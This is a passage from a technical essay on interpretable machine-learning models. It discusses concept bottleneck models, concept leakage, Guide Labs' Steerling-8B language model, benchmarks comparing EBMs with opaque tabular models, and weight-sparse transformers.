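Rudin's fidelity argument applies to the first three, because the reader sees a simpler stand-in for what makes the predictions. The tests can fail to detect this because they use small artificial datasets, and on such simple data the hidden part may have little error left to correct. The ranks come from the 65 benchmark datasets, so a score of 0.71 doesn't establish that anyone could simulate HingeEBM on the datasets where it ranked so well. Measuring the gap between the printed equation and the model's predictions on those datasets would settle the question, and printing that gap would warn readers, much as the residual does in Pan and colleagues' breakdown.

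The score also depends on which language model takes the tests. GPT-5.4 more often declined to answer when the description lacked the information, and HingeEBM's score fell to 50% with it. When GPT-5.4 also took the tests during the search, the best new models scored between 0.71 and 0.73, only slightly above linear regression's 0.69.

An approximate description can still be useful. On a BLADE question about mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed slopes led agents to report that gender had a small effect, and their grades improved. The direction and rough size of an effect are enough for such a question, but an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused them needs the whole calculation.

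Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can read the new models, and there are reasons to expect people's results to differ from those of language models. A person can take in an EBM's curve at a glance from a plot, but a language model that receives it as text has to work through a long table of numbers. EBMs scored 49% with GPT-4o and about zero with GPT-5.4. On the other hand, language models can multiply four-decimal coefficients that most people would not attempt without a calculator. Some models, such as a tree with four leaves, suit both kinds of reader, but a high score from a language model is not a substitute for testing people.

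### Models built on questions

The methods described so far produce models that run without a language model. Another approach still uses a language model after training, but only to answer simple questions. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced text bottleneck models, which score a text on a few named concepts and pass only these scores to a linear model. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 supplied the scores.

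Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, developed a more careful way to choose the questions. Their model is

chance of the outcome = σ(θ0 + θ1 a1 + ... + θK aK),

where each a is a language model's answer to a question (1 for yes, 0 for no), each θ is a weight, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. There are usually only about five questions. To improve the set, the program drops one question and shows the language model which key phrases best predict the outcome in half of the data. The language model proposes replacements and answers them for every case. The program then tests a proposal on the other half. If the new question makes the outcomes there at least as likely as the old one did, it replaces the old one. If it makes them half as likely, it has a 50% chance of doing so. These occasional steps backwards stop the search from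 settling too early on a mediocre set.

Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions, this procedure finds the best questions even if the language model's suggestions are poor. The proof covers the choice of questions and takes the answers as given. The final prediction is harder to read because it combines many versions of the formula with different questions.

One test added four questions about doctors' notes to a hospital's existing model, which used laboratory results and similar data to predict which heart-failure patients would return. The questions raised the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.64. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who returned than to a random patient who did not.) The improvement is modest, and it is uncertain because there were only 500 test patients. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the questions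 at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and no other method's inputs scored above 2.1. Some questions also suggested actions the hospital could take, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments.

### Opacity in the answers

In a question-based model, readers can see how the answers produce a prediction, but not how the language model arrived at those answers. Suppose a readmission model starts from a baseline of −1.5, adds 0.9 for a history of drug use and 0.5 for uncontrolled diabetes, and subtracts 0.6 if a follow-up appointment is scheduled. A patient recorded as having both risk factors and no appointment gets a total of −0.1, which is a 48% chance of readmission. If the note actually says "denies drug use" and the language model misread it, the correct total is −1.0, a 27% chance. Readers could not detect this mistake from the arithmetic alone.

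Transparent models have always relied on inputs from less transparent sources. MYCIN relied on the doctor's report of the stain, and a bank's GAM relies on the credit bureau's record of missed payments. Someone needs to be able to check and correct these inputs. A nurse can read the note to see whether it mentions drug use and correct the language model's answer, and the formula immediately gives the new risk. But Feng and colleagues' readmission model also learned questions about whether the patient had a "complex medical history" or was "stable at discharge". Two doctors could reasonably disagree about these, so there is no clear fact to check the language model's answers against.

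Letting the language model give partial answers makes this worse. Feng and colleagues use the example "does this bird have a gray breast?" For a bird with a blue breast, a person would answer no, or 0. A system with graded answers may give 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray, and the model predicting the species can then use the 0.2 as a clue. This is concept leakage, where a named variable carries information that its name does not mention. The weight on "gray breast" then no longer means what it appears to mean. Leakage is particularly severe when the answers and the prediction are trained together. Feng and colleagues never do this, though they allow occasional probabilities when the language model is unsure.

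An uncertain answer can also be a useful warning. When the researchers showed a bird classifier a dog wearing rainbow wings and asked about "vibrant feathers", the language model answered 0.5 and wrote that the wings had no real feathers. Anyone who read that comment would know not to trust the classification.

Rules in code avoid the problem but cover fewer cases. Kumar and colleagues also had CLIPPER write Python functions that extract values such as age and sodium level from patient notes. About 96% of the values the functions returned were correct, but they found only 91% of those requested. When such a function misses a value, a programmer can see which wording it failed to recognise and correct the code. A language model would handle more wordings, but its errors are harder to trace, and its answers may change when the company that runs it updates it. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness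 for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues use a small language model to label the concepts. A hospital could run a model of that size itself and keep it unchanged, although its answers would be no easier to explain.

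## Building named concepts into a language model

The question-based models above suit tasks with a single outcome, such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital, but not tasks like writing a letter, which involves choosing hundreds of words. For open-ended tasks, engineers can build named concepts into the language model, so that its score for each possible next word is a sum that includes the concepts' contributions. The descriptions of these concepts come first, and training fits the model's internal numbers to them, whereas an activation reader such as the natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal numbers after training.

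### From bird features to language models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. To identify a bird in a photograph, such a model first estimates named concepts like "red throat" and "forked tail", and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species, with a separate loss for each. The second step is usually a weighted sum, so each concept makes a separate contribution to the prediction, like an input to a GAM. If the model wrongly detects a red throat, a birdwatcher can correct that value and get a new prediction.

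Species can differ in ways that aren't on the list, and a strict bottleneck discards this information. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe hybrid models that recover it through a side channel, a set of unnamed variables that the predictor uses alongside the named ones. They still count these models as interpretable by design, but note that the side channel makes the explanation match the computation less closely.

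*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, by Sun and colleagues, extended the hybrid design to language models that classify and generate text. If the side channel also carried the named concepts, changing a named variable might have little effect on the output. Sun and colleagues therefore use adversarial training, in which a second network learns to detect the concepts in the side channel and the model learns to prevent this detection.

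### When a variable carries more than its name

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces concept leakage, the problem in the "gray breast" example, to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a variable for predicting its concept, but nothing penalises it for carrying other information. The "red throat" variable could even encode the entire photograph and still have a low concept loss.

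Leakage makes corrections unreliable too. Suppose the "red throat" variable is usually 2.1 for red-throated birds in woods and 2.6 for those over water, and the predictor has learned to use the difference. A birdwatcher who wants to mark the throat as red has to set the variable to a number, usually the 95th percentile of its values across the data. If that number is 2.6, the predictor will also treat the correction as evidence that the bird was over water.

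Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss to discourage this. In outline:

total loss = species loss + β × concept loss + γ × (distance of each variable from its target)²

Here β and γ set the strength of each part. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The woodland birds and the water birds then have the same target, so any difference between them adds to the loss.

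Leakage can be so serious that a model predicts accurately even when its concepts are meaningless. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested an earlier method that marks a concept as present only in images of the classes it belongs to. When they replaced the concepts with random words, the method still matched the accuracy of the opaque model it started from, using only one or two concepts per prediction. This is possible because a concept marked only in images of one class effectively identifies that class, whatever the concept is called.

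Their own method, the subject of MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, takes its concepts from an image model that already performs the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into many rarely active features, extracts the features that the image model has learned.
2. GPT-4.1 sees 10 images that activate a feature and 10 that do not, and gives the feature a name.
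3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. The researchers train a new set of concept variables on these labels. A weighted sum of the variables predicts the class.

The researchers train new variables because they regard GPT-4.1's name for a feature as only a hypothesis about what the feature does. To limit leakage, they also keep the number of influential concepts small. For each prediction, they count the fewest concepts that account for 95% of the total size of all contributions, and they adjust the model until this count averages five. (MIT News describes five as a limit on every prediction.) On bird photographs, real concepts did better than random words at an average of five, but about the same at an average of ten. With the average at five, the model named the right species 73.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the original opaque model.

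A reader can use such an explanation to correct a mistake by the model. In one case, the model misclassified an image from a skin-lesion dataset as basal cell carcinoma, a type of cancer, because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct class. A doctor who looked at the image could make the same correction. But the explanation does not show why the model detected the nests, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the step from image to concepts "remains a black-box".

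### How Steerling-8B scores a word

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, applies the idea on a much larger scale. The company Guide Labs released it in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the paper's results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announces a platform built on the model and invites partners to get in touch.

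Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a "semantic card" for people to read. The card has a short label, a one-sentence description and a list of characteristic words.

Steerling writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the token it is most confident about first. For each position, its network produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary language model compares h directly with each word in its vocabulary to get that word's score. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

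h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts have cards from the start. The unknown concepts, about three times as many, are ones that the model learns without labels. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out. Each concept has a fixed direction, which is also a list of numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. Its contribution to a word's score is

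activation × alignment,

where the alignment measures how strongly the concept's direction favours that word.

Suppose Steerling is completing the sentence "The bank turned down her application for a ___". Its score for "loan" might break down as follows:

| Term | Activation | Alignment with "loan" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: consumer lending | 0.7 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
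| Known: river geography | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| Residual | | | +0.5 |
| Score for "loan" | | | +4.0 |

The model converts the scores of all possible words into probabilities together, so one word's score means little by itself. If the concept "consumer lending" adds 2.1 to the score for "loan" and 2.4 to the score for "mortgage", it makes "mortgage" more likely relative to "loan", even though it raises both scores. To find out why one word scored higher than another, a reader has to compare the tables for both.

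Madsen and colleagues define the residual as h minus the other two parts, so in normal use the three parts always add up to exactly h, the same numbers that an ordinary model would use. This is weak evidence that the concepts matter, because the sum would be just as exact if the concepts were random words. Training has to make the concepts matter, for example by randomly removing parts of the residual so that the model learns to score words without relying on it.

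A separate loss teaches the model to detect the known concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so the program combines the activations of the tokens that the model is filling in:

chance that the concept appears = 1 − (1 − k1)(1 − k2)...(1 − kn)

Three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.71. One high activation anywhere in a passage labeled as containing the concept is enough to make the loss low, so the model does not learn from these labels which words express the concept.

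### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training meets five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output will change when someone changes a variable. Switching off "consumer lending" should lower the score for "loan" by 2.1.
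3. Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of this kind.
4. Interpretation: each card accurately describes its variable.
5. Coverage: the variables in the explanation account for at least a certain share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest as a residual.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, which concerns what a variable does. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the card fits the variable and how much of the prediction the explanation covers. The definition doesn't specify the largest error allowed for agreement or the smallest share of the prediction required for coverage, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on the limits its developers choose.

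Concept leakage can break semantic faithfulness while leaving causal faithfulness intact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Suppose it adds 0.9 to the score for "he" in a report on a football match. Switching it off lowers the score by 0.9, as the explanation predicts. But someone checking whether the model assumed the player was a man would see only "sports" and probably look no further.

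Rudin's fidelity argument is a limited guide to models like Steerling. It concerns explanations that compute something different from the model, but in these models a concept's name can be misleading even when the numbers attached to it are exactly right.

### How Guide Labs made the concept library

No existing list of concepts covered enough subjects, so Guide Labs made its own with a system called Atlas:

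1. The team took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages.
2. An open language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each passage 10 to 15 tags for features such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
3. A program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong together. The team dropped about 17,000 clusters that Mistral rated as incoherent.
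4. Mistral wrote a label and a description for each remaining cluster, and the team merged near-duplicates.
5. The team trained a small model to apply the labels and ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 38% of the concepts are scientific, which reflects the mix of documents.

Some of the labels fit their passages loosely. A language model rated the fit from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the topic was at least minimally present. Mistral's original tags averaged 3.62, but the labels that the small model applied to new passages averaged 2.94. Steerling learned its known concepts from the small model's labels. People who rated small samples of the earlier tags and concepts gave slightly higher scores than the language model did.

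A language model can also give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each one, they listed the words with the highest lift:

lift = frequency of the word in the concept's passages / frequency of the word in all passages

In the first phase, nine annotators saw the word lists for 100 concepts without the labels. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept. They gave a 4 or 5 to 55% of the lists they saw, and a 1 or 2 to 17%. In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

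| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

The annotators could clearly tell suitable names from unsuitable ones, and they liked the language model's names at least as much as those written by people. This is good evidence that Atlas usually names real patterns in text, although 34 concepts is a small sample of more than 33,000. However, the word lists come from the labelled passages and the study did not involve Steerling, so Steerling's "sports" variable could still have learned something other than what the card describes.

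Madsen and colleagues compared the cards with the trained model by finding the words that each concept's direction favours most and asking a language model to rate how well they matched the concept's card. The final version of Steerling averaged 3.81 out of 5. This check could reveal a "sports" direction that strongly favours "he", but not a variable whose activation is slightly higher for men's matches than for women's.

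### Leakage and the residual in Steerling

Guide Labs tried to limit leakage by training Steerling partly on correct concept values. At first, the training program always replaced the model's own activations with the labeled values, which left no room for hidden information. By the end of the main training stage it did so half the time, and in the next stage it phased the replacement out, because no labels are available when people use the model. Madsen and colleagues themselves warn that when a model relies on its own activations, training it to predict words can add extra information to them.

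Another loss discourages overlap between the known and unknown concepts, but it does not separate the known concepts from one another. Atlas has 38 labels for references to demographic groups, but even a perfect label for gender would not prevent the "sports" concept from also encoding gender. Madsen and colleagues report four measures of interpretability, none of which directly tests for this leakage.

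One of those measures, concept contribution, shows how much of the scoring depends on the residual. It ignores signs and calculates

(known + unknown) / (known + unknown + residual).

In the "loan" example, the known concepts add up to 2.0, so the result is (2.0 + 1.5) / (2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5), or 87.5%. Steerling's average was 87.6% after the second training stage and 89.3% after Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions.

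These figures include the unknown concepts, which had no descriptions during training, so they don't measure the share of each prediction that people can understand. In the example, the known concepts supply only half of the score. Removing the residual would raise the figures to 100% without making any unknown concept easier to understand. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model but kept the residual because performance suffered too much without it.

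### Steering

If the concepts are part of the computation, changing them should change what the model writes. To steer Steerling towards a concept, the program adds the concept's direction to the network's internal numbers at every position still blank. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Steerling continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

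| Training stage and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was worse. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. Steering failed the validity condition set by Madsen and colleagues, who attribute the failure to the training, which never included an added direction.

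They therefore included steering in the second stage, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens. The program added a concept's direction and trained the model both to activate the concept and to favour words typical of it. In two short runs that differed only in this training, the combined score was 1.19 with it and 1.09 without. The final second-stage model did better than before, but its combined score was still no higher than a simple prompt had achieved on the earlier version.

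Steering away from a concept by subtracting its contribution from every word's score can make unrelated words more likely. When the researchers did this for "academic and commercial publishing", words about publishing became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their alignment with the concept was negative. The program now lowers the scores of only those words that align positively with the concept. Negative alignment also matters when reading a table of contributions, since a concept may lower the score of a word that has nothing to do with the concept's card.

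### What the concepts leave unexplained

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest belong to an ordinary network that turns the text into h. The table for "loan" shows that "consumer lending" had an activation of 0.7, but not how the network computed that value. Madsen and colleagues say that inherent interpretability, as they define it, does not make the whole model understandable.

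Steerling has two other tools that help with this. One estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output by comparing the word with a blank. Steerling learned to fill in blanks throughout its training, so it can treat a blank as missing information, which most language models could not. The other tool searches the training data. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token to its training data. Madsen and colleagues claim less. They say the tool finds similar passages but does not establish that those passages influenced the output.

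The library also limits what an explanation can express, because most of its concepts are topics. In the loan GAM, "missed payments" is a fact about the applicant. If a bank used Steerling to assess the same person, a large contribution from "consumer lending" would show that the topic of lending had made a certain word more likely, but not whether two years in the job had counted for or against the applicant.

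All published tests of Steerling seem to come from Guide Labs. An outside forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The arithmetic partly addresses this concern, since changing an activation changes the score if the residual stays fixed. But h already determines the score before the module splits it into concepts, so the named concepts could still mostly describe a result computed elsewhere in the network. Guide Labs has released the model, so outsiders could test this by removing the residual and the unknown concepts and measuring how often the model's answers stay the same.

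## Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin's proposal would ban an opaque model only where a transparent one predicts equally well, so its effect depends on how often that happens. The evidence differs for tabular data, for text and images, and for general language models.

### Tables with meaningful columns

Rudin calls it a myth that making a model more interpretable must reduce its accuracy. She writes that on well-prepared tables where every column is meaningful, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists. In her own example, the New York grid project, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She also criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability but has no units and no data behind it.

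Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This claim is modest because opaque models could still be more accurate on average.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on which transparent model is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 real datasets, without any opaque models for comparison. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes. A study that includes only one transparent model may therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost through transparency,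 because another might have suited the data better. Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce sparse models took much longer to train.

TabArena, a public benchmark, sets EBMs beside strong opaque models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They took the EBM's tuning options from its developers, so it had a fair chance. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one model beats another:

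chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

The table shows results after tuning and combining several versions of each model. LightGBM is a boosted-tree program whose trees can mix any number of inputs, unlike an EBM's. TabPFNv2 is a version of TabPFN, the neural network for tables. Improvability is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a model's error.

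| Model | Elo rating | Chance of beating the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,292 | | 14.4% |
| TabPFNv2 | 1,414 | 67% | 8.3% |
| LightGBM | 1,532 | 80% | 8.3% |

The EBM usually performs slightly worse than LightGBM. Suppose the best model for a loan dataset has an AUC of 0.90, or an error of 0.10. At average improvability, LightGBM would have an error of 0.10/(1 − 0.083), or 0.109, and the EBM an error of 0.117. Given 1,000 pairs of applicants, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, LightGBM would rank about 891 pairs correctly and the EBM about 883. The figures for TabPFNv2 are harder to interpret because it runs only on datasets with up to 10,000 training cases, so a ranking of all the models has to fill in its missing results.

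The EBM's rating also comes from a combination of many EBMs. When the outcome is a quantity, the average of several EBMs is still a sum of curves, though it may have more pair terms to read. When the outcome is yes or no, averaging their probabilities generally produces a model that is no longer a GAM. A single EBM that a person could read might do worse.

### Newer opaque models for tables

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a type of network trained in advance, often on artificial tables. A bank would give it a table of past loans and a new applicant's details, and it would predict the outcome in one pass, without training on the bank's data. Erickson and colleagues found that such models do best on small datasets. Rudin expects complex models to have trouble with noisy outcomes. That trouble should be worst when data is scarce, but a network that learned from many other tables may avoid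 much of it.

These models have improved quickly. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a TabArena ranking in which TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo rating of 1,859, which is 567 points above the EBM's 2025 rating. This difference is only a rough guide because Elo ratings also depend on which other models are included.

The accuracy advantage over boosted trees is smaller than the ratings suggest. *TabTune* (2025) puts it at 2 to 4 percentage points. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. The advantage also varies between datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on eight datasets, most of them medical. TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) but lost on two large collections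 of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

None of these three comparisons includes a transparent model. Together with TabArena, they suggest that Rudin's claim is roughly right about the size of the differences, but that the best opaque models now have a real lead on many tables. The agent-designed HingeEBM came close to TabPFN with a hidden part that its printed equation left out.

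One way to narrow the gap is to make only the last step of a foundation model readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace that step with a weighted average of past outcomes:

prediction = w1 y1 + w2 y2 + ... + wn yn.

For a loan, y is 1 for each past applicant who defaulted and 0 for each who repaid, and the applicants' weights add up to 1. If those who defaulted have a total weight of 0.43, the estimated chance of default is 43%. On 55 datasets, this method performed about as well as existing foundation models. A loan officer could look up the past applicants with the largest weights, but the network that computes the similarity between applicants is still opaque.

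To settle whether transparency reduces accuracy in lending or medicine, researchers would need to compare a single explainable boosting machine (EBM), small enough to read, with the current best foundation model on data from that field. They should report how many decisions would change as well as which model performs better, because a hospital may accept eight more wrongly ranked pairs in 1,000 in exchange for a model its doctors can check.

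### Correcting the data

Rudin's main reply to people who believe in the trade-off is that a readable model helps people correct their data, which can raise accuracy more than a better algorithm would. Benchmarks don't test this because they keep each dataset fixed.

In the New York project, the data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. The team's models revealed errors in these records and false assumptions about how the data had been produced. The most accurate models the team found were sparse and used meaningful inputs it had constructed during the project.

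This is good evidence for inspecting a model during development, but weaker evidence for using a transparent model to make the final predictions. A team can also train an opaque model on the corrected records, and that model may gain just as much. Rudin describes one project with no comparison group, so it is also unclear whether analysts could have found the same errors by applying SHAP to an opaque model.

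A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. Several teams would correct the same messy records, half using an EBM and half using an opaque model with post-hoc explanations. The researchers would then train both types of model on each team's corrected data and test them on records that experts had checked. If the EBM teams' data produced better models of both types, readability would have helped people correct the data. If EBMs also matched the opaque models when trained on the same corrected data, there would be little reason to switch to an opaque model at the end.

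### Text and images

Single words and pixels carry little meaning by themselves, so a transparent model of text or images first needs variables that people can name. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much information these variables leave out. The bird classifier described earlier lost 3 percentage points. Aug-GAM was 5.2 points less accurate than BERT on financial sentences and made more than three times as many errors.

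Gao and colleagues write in their survey of interpretable language models that strict concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy. Besides adding a side channel, developers can use concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single number. The list for "red throat" can distinguish different kinds of red throat, but it also has more room for information unrelated to throats.

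Concept leakage complicates accuracy comparisons, since a concept bottleneck model may match an opaque model only because its concepts carry hidden information. The bird classifier's 3-point loss in accuracy is more informative, because the classifier did better with real concepts than with random words when it used about five concepts per prediction.

A fair test would be to train the same network with and without a bottleneck, vary the number of concepts, and repeat each bottleneck run with random words in place of the real concepts. Comparing the real-concept runs with the unconstrained network would measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses, and comparing them with the random-word runs would indicate whether the choice of concepts affects accuracy. Rudin says that some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy, and this test could show which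 ones.

### What Steerling's concepts cost

To find out whether concepts make a general language model weaker, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models before building Steerling-8B. They used two types: autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models like Steerling, which fill in blanks. They trained each type with and without the concept module, making four families, and measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. For each family, they did the following:

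1. They fixed a budget of computing power and trained four to six models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that each used about the same total.
2. They fitted a curve to the losses and took its lowest point, L, as the best loss that the budget could buy.
3. They repeated this for four budgets and fitted L = a × C^α, where C is the budget.

The exponent α is negative, and a more negative value means that the loss falls faster as computing power grows.

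| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the effect on the exponents as a small, fixed offset for each type, and conclude that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. But a fixed offset in an exponent means that the performance gap changes with scale. Taken literally, these figures mean that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others. A more likely explanation, which Madsen and colleagues offer, is that the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and holds back its performance, so models with concepts have more to gain from growing. The trend is evidence against a penalty that grows quickly with scale, but it doesn't show how big the penalty is in a large model.

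The experiments also cover a narrower range of compute than Madsen and colleagues say. They describe it as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B took nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets. A more flexible formula, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast is fairly good, but it covers only models with concepts, so it can't show what an 8-billion-parameter model would gain by dropping them.

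With an exponent of −0.060, making up for a fixed penalty of even 1% in loss takes about 18% more computing power, since 1.01^(1/0.060) is about 1.18. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept module's share of the parameters to fall from 4% in Steerling to below 1% in frontier models. That forecast assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, although they hope to extend it to millions of concepts.

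They also compared Steerling with other open models of similar size. The table shows the models' average scores, in per cent, on seven tests before instruction tuning and on a partly different set of six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
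| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | none |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction tuning, the other six models average 57.8, which puts Steerling about 11% behind. Madsen and colleagues describe the gap as within approximately 10% and point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times more computing power. After instruction tuning, Steerling is 26% behind the average of the other five. The change of tests may partly explain the wider gap, but the later scores are closer to what users would experience.

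Neither gap measures how much the concepts reduce accuracy. Steerling used less computing power, and its training involved mistakes that had little to do with interpretability. The later stages blanked out too much of the text, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A second stage of training, which addressed both problems, raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

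Smaller trials, with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, tested individual changes to the design. Removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Steerling's accuracy thus depends partly on the residual, which lets through some information that nobody can read. In another trial, the training program kept supplying the correct values of the known concepts half of the time instead of phasing them out. The concepts then matched their descriptions much better, and the models' abilities were unaffected.

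The most useful comparison would be with a second 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, trained on the same data with the same computing power but without concepts. A third version, with concepts but no residual, would show how much accuracy is lost with a stricter design. Repeating the comparison at several larger sizes would provide the only direct evidence about frontier models, which are far more capable than any model in the table.

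### Making the whole network sparse

Steerling's concepts make the last step of the computation readable. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the rest readable too, but with much greater drawbacks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and limited the number of nonzero weights, which are the numbers that connect one part of a network to another. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

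The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance good. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

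A circuit this small lets people predict mistakes. Another circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

According to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, both to train and to run, than ordinary models of comparable ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes it easier to understand but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both easier to understand and more capable, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond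 tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the small circuits they worked out by hand took about a day each.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret many of the remaining weights individually, unlike those in ordinary models. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable, but it doesn't reduce the computing power they need. The next test is whether the circuits stay small on harder tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, but admit that more capable models may work in ways that have no simple description.

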